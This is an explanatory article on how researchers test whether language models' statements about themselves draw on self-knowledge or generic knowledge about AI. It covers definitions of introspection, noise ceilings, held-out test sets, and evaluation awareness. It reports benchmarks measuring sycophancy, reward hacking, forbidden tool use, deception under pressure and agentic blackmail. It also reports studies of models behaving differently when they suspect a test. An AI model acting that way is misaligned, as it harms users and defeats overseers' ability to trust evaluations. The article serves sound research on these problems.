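# How to test whether a language model's self-reports reflect that model or general knowledge about AI

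## What a model's statement about itself can be based on

A language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained to continue a conversation in the role of an assistant. People routinely ask them what they would do in some situation, what they prefer, or how sure they are of an answer. The answer to such a question is a self-report. Reliable self-reports would help developers, because they cannot test a model in every setting where it will work, and asking takes far less effort than testing. But a self-report can be correct even when the model has no information about itself in particular, and most experiments in this field try to address that problem.

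In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B how many times out of 100 it would abandon a correct answer to an exam question if the user objected and insisted on a different option. Llama answered 0 for every exam subject. But when they tested it on 20 questions per subject with a user who pushed back, Llama did abandon correct answers, more often in some subjects than in others. For the subject that the paper uses as its illustration, Llama also answered 0 when the question was about "a capable AI assistant" instead of "you". The matching answers suggest that Llama's prediction about itself may not have been based on anything specific to Llama.

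### How a model comes to produce such a sentence

A language model processes text in small pieces and, at each step, computes how probable every candidate for the next piece is. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, adjustable numbers that can number more than a trillion, according to Scientific American. During pretraining, a program runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to make each piece that actually came next more probable. Engineers choose the text and the training goal, but nobody sets the weights by hand, so nobody can look up in a design document where the model's answer about itself comes from.

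Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant replies helpfully. It turns a model that continues text of any kind into one that answers questions. The weights then stay fixed during ordinary use.

The text a model is given changes from one use to the next. A prompt is the text that people give the model to respond to, and it often includes a system prompt, which the company places before the user's messages. The context is all the text the model can read when it answers: the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own earlier output. As the model processes the context, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, which differ for every text. A self-report can draw only on information in the weights, the context, or the activations that the model computes from the two.

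### Where the sentence can come from

The web is full of writing about AI assistants, and a model trained on it can describe how a typical assistant behaves. A model drawing on this generic knowledge will say "I would not give up a correct answer" if that is how people write about assistants, regardless of how it behaves itself. Blandfort and Pawar think that most of the self-descriptions they collected came from generic knowledge. The answers stayed stable when they repeated the questions, and different models gave similar ones. When asked whether they would use a forbidden tool under pressure, all the models in the study gave the same flat denial. They add that nothing in pretraining rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. Their explanation fits the pattern, but they did not trace any answer back to particular training text, so the cause has not been demonstrated.

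A model can answer a question about itself even when there is no fact for the answer to describe. In *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models*, Pikuliak (2024) asked ChatGPT how far it agreed with the statement "You regularly make new friends", on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 6 (strongly disagree). It answered 4. Pikuliak argues that models generate answers that suit the prompt, and a personality questionnaire calls for a number.

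Developers also write descriptions of their own models, and a model can repeat them. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a line from the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 stating that, when users are rude, Claude need not apologise and "can insist on kindness and dignity". Anthropic, which makes Claude, added the same line to the prompts of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. A user who asked any of the three models how it handles insults could have got a paraphrase of that line, whether or not the models handle insults alike. The prompt that Anthropic publishes for Claude Opus 5 also describes "Claude" in the third person, stating that it answers questions about message limits by saying that it doesn't know and pointing to the support site.

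These descriptions are not always in the context. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the prompts open every conversation on the company's website and in its mobile apps, but that updates to them do not apply to the programming interface through which outside software reaches the models. The same model can therefore have a written answer to a question in its context on the website or in the apps, but not when it is asked through the interface. Outsiders often cannot check whether the context contains such an answer. Willison (2026) reported that, as of April 2026, Anthropic was the only major AI company to publish the system prompts of its chat products.

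A developer can instead put a description into the weights by fine-tuning, so that it doesn't appear in the context. Such a description can become outdated, and the fine-tuning itself can cause this by changing the model's behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how often each had answered "yes" to various kinds of question. The models got better at predicting those rates, but their behaviour also shifted. On the paper's measure of yes-or-no tendencies, the shift was only 0.05 for Gemma-4-31B but 0.27 for Llama-3.3-70B, so Llama's self-description partly matched its behaviour before the fine-tuning rather than after it.

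A model can also base a statement about itself on the conversation so far. If it has held its ground twice in the same chat, it can continue the pattern and call it a habit, but anyone else who read the chat could do the same. Blandfort and Pawar gave models their own measured rates in some situations and asked them to predict the rest. The predictions correlated with the measured behaviour at 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same records. Text in the context can also mislead a model. *Counterfactual Self Reports Not Well Posed* (2026) reports that worked examples built on the wrong source shifted the reports of three openly available models towards that source's answers.

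A model can also pick up a self-description along with a behaviour, even if nobody wrote the description. If a company fine-tunes a model on thousands of conversations in which an assistant sticks to correct answers under pressure, the training makes the model firmer. It may also make sentences such as "I stand by my answers" more probable, because they fit the kind of speaker in the examples. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports an effect of this general sort, as its title indicates. The self-description then matches the behaviour because both came from the same training, and it need not draw on the tendency it describes (the literature calls this causal bypassing).

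Finally, a model may have some access to its own states as it answers, and this possibility makes self-reports worth studying in their own right. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) use "introspection" only for knowledge that originates in such states and not in training data. A model could plausibly have this kind of knowledge about its confidence. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* points out that a model's output probabilities tend to track how often its answers are right. The model cannot read those probabilities directly, but its activations may carry a signal that correlates with them. If a model used that signal to report that it would stand by a particular answer, the report would be about that model.

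Even then, it is unclear how far the access could reach. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the activations that produce an answer contain what the model is about to say, but that no single computation contains the rate at which the model gives way across hundreds of conversations. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not look inside the models. If they are right, access might support "I am sure of this answer" but not a claim about many occasions, such as "I would never give up a correct answer".

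### Why a correct answer does not settle it

Measuring a model's behaviour can show whether its self-report is true, but not what the report is based on, because each source yields a true report under some fairly ordinary condition.

| Source of "I would not give up a correct answer" | When the sentence is true |
|---|---|
| Training text about chatbots | This model behaves like the assistants in the text |
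| A developer's description, in the prompt or the weights | The model behaves as the developer intended, and nothing has changed since |
| The conversation so far | The model goes on as it began |
| A self-description acquired along with the behaviour | The training shaped the sentence and the behaviour in the same direction |
| Access to the model's own states | The states that the model draws on also drive the behaviour |

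Several of these sources can apply at once. If assistants in general hold firm, and a company has trained its model to hold firm and describes it that way, every source leads to the same true statement. A researcher who scores the statement as correct learns about the model's behaviour but can't tell which source the statement came from. A higher score doesn't settle this, because a model with better generic knowledge will also score higher. A wrong answer doesn't rule out access either, since fine-tuning might favour a flattering reply over an accurate one. To tell the sources apart, a researcher needs cases where they would lead to different answers, or a comparison with someone who has only some of them.

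### Nisbett and Wilson's observers

Psychologists ran into this problem with people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which researchers controlled what might influence a person, so they could check whether the person's own explanation was right.

In one study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were chosen to influence their answers to later questions. For example, learning "ocean-moon" was expected to make a student more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the target word rose from 10% to 20%. The experimenters then asked the students why they had given their answers. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used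 it, or that they liked the box. When asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said there had probably been an effect, but these reports did not match the effects the experimenters had estimated. For some target words nobody reported an influence, and for others more than twice as many students reported one as the experimenters estimated had been influenced.

Nisbett and Wilson also described the study to people who had not taken part and asked how likely each word pair was to affect each answer. These observers' guesses correlated with the students' reports about themselves. Both sets of judgments correlated slightly negatively with the true effects.

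The students' answers show that they were wrong about their own responses, and the observers' answers suggest where the students' explanations came from. The observers had no memory of sitting in the experiment, only a general idea of what makes a person think of a detergent, yet they gave much the same account. We therefore don't need to assume that the students used anything more. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own responses are usually judging how plausible a cause sounds, using theories largely taken from their culture.

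The comparison with observers matters even more when the self-reports are right. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant's intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility, then reported how each detail had affected each judgment. For intelligence, their reports correlated with the true effects at 0.94. This alone does not show self-knowledge, because observers who never saw the file, and heard only a summary of each detail, reached 0.98. The observers could draw on common knowledge, such as that good credentials make a person seem intelligent. On the other judgments, the readers were much less accurate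 (−0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy, 0.11 for flexibility), and the observers did about equally badly.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a new criterion, under which a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports observers can give from a general description.

The criterion has held up better than the sweeping conclusion about people. Nisbett and Wilson chose their situations partly because they expected subjects to be wrong, so the error rates are weak evidence about everyday life, and they conceded that the studies do not show that people could never be accurate. The correlations in the job-applicant experiment compare averages over just five details, so they could easily miss a reader who knew how she differed from the rest. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that the review of earlier research was selective, and that treating similarity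 between subjects and observers as evidence of missing access confounds the test. The second objection has some merit, because someone with real access and someone with a good theory will agree whenever the theory is right, so their agreement doesn't show whether the subject had access. The dispute went on for years. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* treats it as typical of the polarised positions on introspection, with Ericsson and Simon arguing in 1984 that verbal reports are a rich source of data.

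The case for an observer is, if anything, stronger for language models. People have spent years watching themselves, but a model's weights hold no record of its past conversations unless someone trains it on them. A model can also learn a picture of itself from third-person descriptions of other respondents. Blandfort and Pawar remark that a human cannot, which overstates the contrast, given how much of people's self-explanation Nisbett and Wilson traced to culture. Researchers can also use a model as its own observer, which the psychologists could not do with their subjects. The question about "a capable AI assistant" did this for Llama, and as with the word pairs, the two answers agreed with each other but not with the behaviour.

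## Stating the claim before testing it

Nisbett and Wilson's criterion tests one claim, that a report draws on something an outside observer lacks. "The model knows itself" can mean less than that or much more, so a researcher has to choose a claim before choosing what to measure. The table lists six claims, roughly from weakest to strongest, each with a result that would count against it.

| Claim | Result that would refute it |
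|---|---|
| The report is accurate | The measured behaviour or state differs from the report |
| It is specific to this model | Other models' answers fit this model equally well |
| It changes when the model changes | Researchers change the behaviour and the report stays the same |
| The state it describes causes it | Researchers change only that state and the report stays the same |
| The cause does not run through text the model has written | Someone who reads only that text gives an equally good report |
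| The model represents its own state as such | The state turns directly into words, with no representation of it in between |

A model can behave consistently and still describe its own behavior inaccurately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose between products on behalf of invented characters. Each character had randomly generated preferences, such as how much noise and price matter in a washing machine, and the training text never stated them. They then asked the model to put numbers on those preferences. Early in training, the model's choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its stated preferences correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in the same training run, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

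The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a negative result on specificity. Researchers compared models' stated judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. This result counts against specificity only if the models differ enough for self-knowledge to be detectable.

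A report can also be specific to a model but fail to change when the model does, like a developer's outdated description. Or the report may change along with the model's behaviour without being caused by it, if the same training altered both. So evidence for one of the six claims does not automatically support those above it in the table.

To test whether a model's internal state causes its self-report, researchers have to change that state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) alters the model's activations at one of several positions in a text, or at none, and asks the model which position was altered, if any. The visible text stays the same, so if the answers change with the alteration, the activations must be responsible.

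Atkinson and colleagues looked for a shared cause in a different way, by estimating how much each part of the weights they had added contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting. In 32 models that reported accurately, the two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34, where 1 would mean the same pattern, compared with 0.08 in 32 models that reported badly. This fits the idea that the accurate models choose and report from the same stored preferences, though even in those models the patterns were far from identical. They call a report faithful if it is accurate and grounded if it arises from the process it describes, and they reserve "introspection" for reports that are both.

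### What the definitions of introspection rule out

Other researchers use the word "introspection" for different claims, which is one reason papers in this field can seem to contradict each other. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) gives the most permissive of the main definitions. Under this "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes one of the model's internal states or mechanisms, and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report.

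Comșa and Shanahan try this on two answers from Google's Gemini models. Asked for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process, Gemini wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They reject the account as an imitation of human self-reports, with no relevant link to what went on inside the model. In the other answer, Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and used it to judge whether its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next piece of text, was high or low. A correct judgement passes because the temperature affected the sentence on which Gemini based its judgement.

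In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that this criterion is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the thermometer. If the person reads it and correctly says "I have a fever", the report is accurate and was caused by the state of their own body. But anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer.

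They therefore define introspection as a process that gives information about an AI's internal states more reliably than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less, assuming the third party has no special knowledge of the situation. They call this advantage privileged access, and it doesn't require the reports to be perfect. Gemini's judgement about its temperature doesn't meet this definition, since another model can read the same sentence using no more computation, and in their own tests models did no better on their own sentences than other models did. They add that one might want to exclude very low-level states, because a shortcut for reading off the value of a single artificial neuron would not intuitively count as introspection.

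The condition about effort applies differently to different questions. An outsider who wants to know the second letter of a model's reply can run the model on the prompt. This takes about as much work as asking the model to predict the letter, and is more reliable. To find out how often the model abandons correct answers, the outsider would need hundreds of conversations, while the model can answer in one sentence. Asking saves the most work for tendencies like this, but if Blandfort and Pawar's hypothesis is right, these are also the facts a model is least likely to have access to.

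Binder and colleagues also compare the model with an outsider, but they give the outsider training data instead of limiting its computation. On their definition, a model M1 knows a fact F by introspection if two things hold:

1. M1 reports F correctly when someone asks.
2. A stronger model, M2, does not report F, even with M1's training data and the same question.

M2 may be fine-tuned on the data or read it in its context. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" doesn't count as introspective, because many models can work it out. "I am GPT-4o" is true if GPT-4o writes it, but it probably doesn't count either, because the fine-tuning data or the prompt is likely to contain it. Whether "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" counts depends on the model's training data. If that data included a lot of negative feedback on the model's multiplication, M2 could draw the same conclusion from it. If it didn't,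 the report could be introspective.

Nobody can apply this definition exactly when M1's full training data is unavailable. Binder and colleagues instead gave M2 examples of M1's behaviour and assumed that these were roughly as good.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell what they would do in a hypothetical situation. It calls this policy introspection, and defines it as accurately computing some property of the model's own output, such as its second word, without writing out any reasoning first. Its broader term, mechanistic introspection, also covers facts about the weights and activations. The definition of policy introspection doesn't require a model to predict its output better than an outsider could, so a model could meet it by predicting a word that every model would have produced. The experiments address this by using tasks on which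 models' outputs differ and by comparing each model's predictions with those of other models.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, would call predictions of one's own behaviour "self-modeling" and keep "introspection" for access to internal states. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, sets four criteria for a model's description of such a state:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
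- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right about the type of network it is, but may only be repeating its training.
- Internality: the influence does not pass through the model's earlier output. If researchers push a model towards some topic, it may notice its obsession after a few sentences, but so could anyone else who read them.
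- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state as its own state before or while reporting it.

The last criterion is the hardest to define, and Lindsey explains it with a thought experiment. Researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The sentence is accurate, and the stimulated state caused it without acting through earlier text. But the model need not have recognised that state before producing the word.

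To make this route less likely, Lindsey asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. The right answer is "yes", which a tendency to say "love" does not by itself produce. Some Claude models sometimes answer correctly, but Lindsey says the experiments give only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

### Singh and colleagues' two conditions

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even a correct "yes" does not settle whether the fourth criterion is met. The first of their two conditions for introspection in a strong sense is privileged access. In some experiments, researchers measure a model's activations on many texts, sort the texts into two groups by the result, and ask the model which group a new text belongs to. If the groups separate ethical from unethical actions, the model can answer correctly from the text alone, without any special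 access to its activations.

The May 2026 version of the paper states the condition in symbols. Let t be the text, h(t) the activations (or hidden state) that the model computes from it, and y(t) the label that the model has to report. The mutual information I(a; b) measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and is zero if a tells us nothing about b. The condition is then:

I(t; y(t)) is low, and I(h(t); y(t)) is high.

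In words, the text should reveal little about the label and the hidden state should reveal a lot.

This condition can't literally hold in an ordinary run. A model with fixed weights computes h(t) from t alone, so t already determines anything h(t) reveals about the label. The condition makes sense if "low" means that the label is hard to recover from the text without the model's weights. A later version of the paper similarly requires labels that depend on features of the hidden state that the input alone does not reveal. The problem doesn't arise when researchers add something random to the activations, because the text then no longer determines the hidden state and contains no information about what they added.

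Singh and colleagues' second condition is a second-order process, meaning that the model must have a representation about another of its representations, such as "my answer was a guess". They don't consider privileged access enough, because everything a language model does runs through its hidden states. A model uses its activations to label a film review as positive, but nobody concludes from this that it has introspected on its representation of sentiment.

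They compare this with programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew unusually large. The rule might be reliable, and the alteration would cause the message, but the rule would not be monitoring the state as such.

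This makes the last claim in the table difficult to test from behaviour, since the simple rule and a real monitor could give identical reports. Singh and colleagues want evidence from inside the model too, such as an intervention that disrupts the reports but leaves the ordinary task intact. If no such intervention existed, that would be evidence against a separate monitoring process, but it wouldn't rule one out. They note that some second-order theories don't require monitoring to be separable from the process that performs the task.

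The definitions give different verdicts on the same reports. Where a paper does not discuss a case, the verdict below follows from its wording.

| Definition | The model reads its own odd sentence and correctly says its temperature is high | The model predicts a letter of its own reply better than a second model trained on its behaviour | Stimulation makes the model finish "I am thinking about" with "love" |
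|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Yes | Yes, if the process behind the reply also drives the prediction | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | No, anyone can read the sentence | They count this as evidence of privileged access, though an outsider could run the model | Yes, unless an outsider can detect the stimulation as cheaply |
| Binder and colleagues | Yes, since M2 gets the question but not the sentence | Yes | Yes |
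| Lindsey | No, the cause runs through text | No, this is self-modelling | No, the state turns directly into a word |
| Singh and colleagues | No, the text gives the answer away | No, this shows privileged access but not a second-order process | No, for the same reason |

Some philosophers require more than any of these claims. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that introspection needs a persisting subject whose states the report describes, and that current language models have none. Zakharova also argues that a genuine introspector cannot be wrong about whose state it is reporting, whereas a model that judges its own temperature from a sentence could judge another system's equally well from the same information. Researchers can test this second objection, which is close to the thermometer example, by giving the sentence to another model. None of the results in the first table would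 show whether a model is the right sort of subject, but researchers can test all six claims without settling that question.

### When a weaker claim is enough

A self-report can be useful even if it fails the stricter definitions. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could estimate its uncertainty by generating several hidden answers, measuring how similar they are and telling the user the result. They think developers should encourage such abilities to make models more transparent and increase users' trust. Song and colleagues reply that this is no different in practice from using an external evaluator, since an outsider could generate and compare the answers too. That is true, but most users won't do this themselves, and the report is useful to them as long as it is accurate.

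An auditor who checks a model before its release can also use reports with no privileged access, for instance as a quick list of behaviours to test. Relying on them in place of testing is riskier, because an auditor can't tell from generic knowledge when a model behaves unlike other assistants. A report that replaces testing has to be specific to the model and change when the model changes, but it does not have to come from a second-order process. The rule that prints a message whenever activations grow too large would work well as an alarm.

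## Measuring the behaviour the report is about

To test a self-report, researchers first need an independent measurement of what it describes. If the report is about behaviour, they run the model many times and count what it does. This count is the ground truth, and they should settle it before looking at any self-reports. Otherwise they could choose situations or a scoring rule to fit what the model said.

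The study by Blandfort and Pawar, which supplied the Llama example, does this on a large scale. It compares fifteen methods of predicting the results of nine behavioural evaluations (tests that record what a model does in some kind of situation). It has twelve model entries from six labs, and six of these are small or medium-sized models. The other six are three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. The two versions count separately because reasoning changes how a model behaves, and a self-report should come from the version the researchers measured.

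### Turning behaviour into rates

Each evaluation consists of conditions, which are variants of the same situation. Researchers run the model several times in each condition and calculate how often it shows the behaviour. A prediction method has to predict this rate for each condition.

| Evaluation | Behaviour counted | One condition | Conditions in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | An exam subject | 23 |
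| Capability | Answers correctly | An exam subject | 23 |
| Reward hacking | Picks an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points | An exam subject | 23 |
| DiscrimEval | Favours or disfavours an applicant by age, sex or race | A type of decision and a demographic group | 33 |
| PropensityBench | Uses a forbidden tool under pressure | A task | 10 |
| τ² policy | Breaks an airline's rules when a customer insists | A task | 7 |
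| τ² transfer | Hands the customer to a human | A task | 7 |
| MASK | Asserts something it believes is false under pressure | A topic and a style of prompt | 9 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmails someone, leaks secrets or lets someone die | A scenario with a particular goal or threat | 24 |

The behaviour being measured should depend as little as possible on anything except the model's response. In the airline evaluations, a program checks which tools the model used, so nobody has to interpret the conversation. Capability is a less suitable target because, to predict its score, a model must know the correct answers as well as its own.

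A measured rate is more reliable when it comes from more runs. If a model's true rate is p and researchers observe n independent runs, the typical sampling error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true rate of 30% and 20 runs, this is about 10 percentage points, so a measured rate of 20% or 40% would not be surprising. There were 20 sycophancy questions per subject, but only those the model first answered correctly count towards the rate, so n can be below 20. The airline tasks had eight runs each because every run is a long conversation.

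### Noise ceilings

Sampling error limits how well any prediction can do. Even someone who knew every true rate would not match the measured rates perfectly. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that such a perfect predictor could reach:

c = √(V_true / (V_true + V_error))

Here V_true is the variance of the true rates across conditions, and V_error is the variance that sampling error adds. Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of about 10 points between subjects, and the sampling error is also 10 points. The two variances are equal, so the ceiling is √0.5, or 0.71. With four times as many runs, the error falls to 5 points and the ceiling rises to 0.89.

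A low correlation means little without the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that the reliability of the data allows. A correlation of 0.3 is close to the best possible if the ceiling is 0.35, but poor if it is 0.95. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* about models that predict brain recordings, where a raw score depends on both the quality of the model and the reliability of the data.

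Nobody knows the true rates, so researchers estimate the ceiling from repeated measurements. One common way is to split the runs in half at random, calculate the rates in each half and correlate the two sets. If this correlation is h, the reliability of the full data is 2h/(1 + h), and the ceiling is the square root of that. With h = 0.5, the reliability is 0.67 and the ceiling is 0.82. Researchers sometimes forget the square root, which makes predictions look closer to the ceiling than they are.

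Blandfort and Pawar used simulation instead. They treated each measured rate as the true rate, simulated 300 pairs of repeat measurements with the same number of runs, and correlated the two members of each pair. This probably sets the ceiling too high, because measured rates include sampling error and so vary more than the true rates. In the example with equal variances, this method would give a ceiling of about 0.82 rather than 0.71.

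Estimating the ceiling that noise places on a correlation can make a near-zero result informative. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant text in the prompt changed models' accuracy on individual questions, using 20 trials with the text and 20 without. The changes barely correlated between models. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, noise would have reduced a true correlation of 0.30 to no less than 0.22, so noise alone could not explain the result. The correlation between half-samples averaged 0.73 on that benchmark but 0.50 on another, so researchers need to estimate a ceiling for each evaluation.

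These methods account only for errors that vary between runs. Maier and colleagues show that noise shared between trials raises the estimated ceiling, because the calculation counts it as signal. In a language-model evaluation, a grader that misjudges the same kind of response every time would raise the estimated ceiling in the same way.

### How much of the behaviour is specific to one model

Since self-knowledge can only show up where models differ, Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much they differ by comparing each model's rates with the average rates of the other models. If r_pool is the correlation between the two and c is the noise ceiling, the model-specific share is:

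1 − (r_pool/c)²

The square of a correlation is the share of variance in one set of numbers that the other accounts for. Dividing the correlation by c before squaring corrects for sampling error. With r_pool = 0.6 and c = 0.8, the ratio is 0.75 and its square is 0.56, so about 0.44 of the reliable variation is specific to the model. Without the correction, the answer would be 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, which wrongly counts noise as variation that the model's self-reports could reflect.

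The share was about 0.04 on capability and 0.10 on reward hacking. On the test set, it was 0.62 on PropensityBench, 0.69 on τ² transfer, 0.76 on DiscrimEval and about 0.97 on τ² policy.

The models mostly find the same subjects hard, so there is almost nothing specific to know about any one model's capabilities. If a model's self-report predicts its accuracy no better than a general description of AI does, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks self-knowledge. Accurate predictions are also only weak evidence that the model has it, since they could come from general knowledge about AI.

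On τ² policy, the models break the rules in different situations, so general knowledge about AI helps little, and a model's failure to predict its own behaviour should count for more. But there are only seven test conditions, and two unrelated sets of seven numbers will have a correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 more than a third of the time. A model that sees only the start of a conversation may also fail because it cannot foresee what the customer will do.

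Blandfort and Pawar use the share to rank evaluations and treat it as an upper limit on what self-knowledge could add, since a model may have stable habits it could never report. The estimate also depends on which other models are compared, and a ceiling that is too high inflates it.

### Choosing a score

Correlation measures whether a prediction puts the conditions in the right order and spaces them roughly correctly, but does not measure whether the rates are too high or too low overall. Absolute error is the average distance between predicted and measured rates. Signed bias is the average of predicted minus measured rates, so it shows whether the predictions are too high or too low on average. The table scores three invented predictions for subjects with measured rates of 10%, 20% and 30%.

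| Predicted rates | Correlation | Absolute error | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 1 | 30 points | +30 points |
| 20%, 20%, 20% | Undefined | 6.7 points | 0 |
| 30%, 20%, 10% | −1 | 13.3 points | 0 |

An auditor deciding where to start testing needs the order, so the first prediction is the most useful despite its large error. Checking whether a model breaks a rule less than 5% of the time requires a small absolute error. Signed bias shows whether self-reports are flattering.

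The choice of score can change which method looks better. In Blandfort and Pawar's data, direct self-reports had a slightly smaller absolute error than answers about AI agents in general (0.25 against 0.27) but a lower correlation with behaviour (0.04 against 0.16). They used correlation as the main score and gave constant predictions a zero. When they repeated the analysis using only the rank order of the conditions, no method's average changed by more than 0.05.

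### Behaviour that never varies

Correlation cannot be used if the model behaves the same way in every condition. In the agentic misalignment scenarios, GPT-5.5 took none of the harmful actions in any of the 20 runs in each of 24 conditions. There was no ranking of the conditions to predict, so Blandfort and Pawar had to leave this result out.

They dropped 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation. In nine, the measured rate was zero in every test condition. In the other six, the rates varied but their estimated reliability was below 0.5, which corresponds to a correlation ceiling of 0.71. The exclusions depend only on measured behaviour, so they can't favour one prediction method over another. But they remove some of the best-behaved models from the harmful-behaviour evaluations, which limits what the averages can show about those models.

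If a model never shows a behaviour in any test condition, its denial of that behaviour matches the measurements. In the ten PropensityBench test conditions, the models' flat denial about forbidden tools was correct for three of the twelve entries. Since the other nine gave the same denial, the three correct ones are not evidence of self-knowledge. A measured zero also doesn't prove that a model never does something. A model with a true rate of 14% in one condition would still show no instances in 20 runs about one time in twenty. To test self-knowledge of rare behaviour, researchers need many more runs, or conditions with enough pressure to produce it sometimes.

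### Fixing the analysis in advance

If a researcher tries several wordings of a question and keeps the one that predicts best, some of its apparent success will be luck. Blandfort and Pawar therefore divided the conditions of eight evaluations into a development set and a test set. For instance, they used 34 of the 57 exam subjects for development and 23 for testing. They chose the wording and settings of each method on the development set, then froze them and scored the test set once. For PropensityBench, they kept all the cyber-security tasks for the test set, to see whether a method worked in an area it had not been tuned on. They used the ninth evaluation, agentic misalignment, only for testing.

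They also preregistered their claims, writing down what they expected before scoring any test predictions. Of the thirteen outcomes they expected, nine occurred as written, one in part and three not at all.

One of the failures involved a method that runs the model on newly written scenarios instead of asking it anything. Showing the scenario writer the real test questions improved the correlation by 0.22 on the development set but changed it by −0.01 on the test set. An apparent sign of self-knowledge on two evaluations also disappeared on the test set. Without a separate test set, the paper could have reported both results as findings.

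### When the model suspects a test

All these precautions assume that the model behaves in the evaluation as it does in ordinary use. This assumption can fail when the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If a model follows the rules only when it suspects a test, its claim that it would never break them matches the measured behaviour but is false of ordinary use. An accurate admission that it breaks them would score badly. More runs won't reveal the problem, because the model may behave the same way every time it recognises the test.

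Reading a model's output is not a reliable way to check whether it suspects a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six openly available models. They could use each model's activations to distinguish MASK questions from ordinary user messages better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to MASK questions gave no sign that it suspected a test. The two kinds of text also differ in style, so the activations may partly reflect style rather than a belief about being tested. Still, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the number of suspicions that models voice as only a lower bound on the number they have.

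Even when a model does suspect a test, the suspicion may not affect what it does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates awareness from "evaluation invariance", which means behaving the same whether or not one believes it is a test. Ground truth depends on invariance, and the evidence on that is mixed:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task, stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task.
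- *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether models' own values bias their answers. A note that the prompt was an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models. The note also told them that their behaviour was under test, so some may simply have taken it as a cue to be careful.
- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or removed statements about being tested in the written reasoning of openly available models. This had at most small effects on the answers.

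Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls cannot detect evaluation awareness. Some frontier models had a misbehaviour rate of zero, which could mean that they don't misbehave or that they recognised the test.

Researchers can estimate how suspecting a test affects a model's behaviour by measuring every condition with and without a note about testing. If the note lowers all the rates by the same amount, absolute error and signed bias change but correlations stay the same. If it lowers them mainly in the most obviously artificial conditions, the order of the conditions changes too. Unchanged rates are only partly reassuring, because a model that already suspected a test would have no reason to react to the note.

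It is harder to make a suspicious model behave as though nobody is testing it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. Adjusting activations requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial models.

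## Keeping the answer out of the prompt and the conversation

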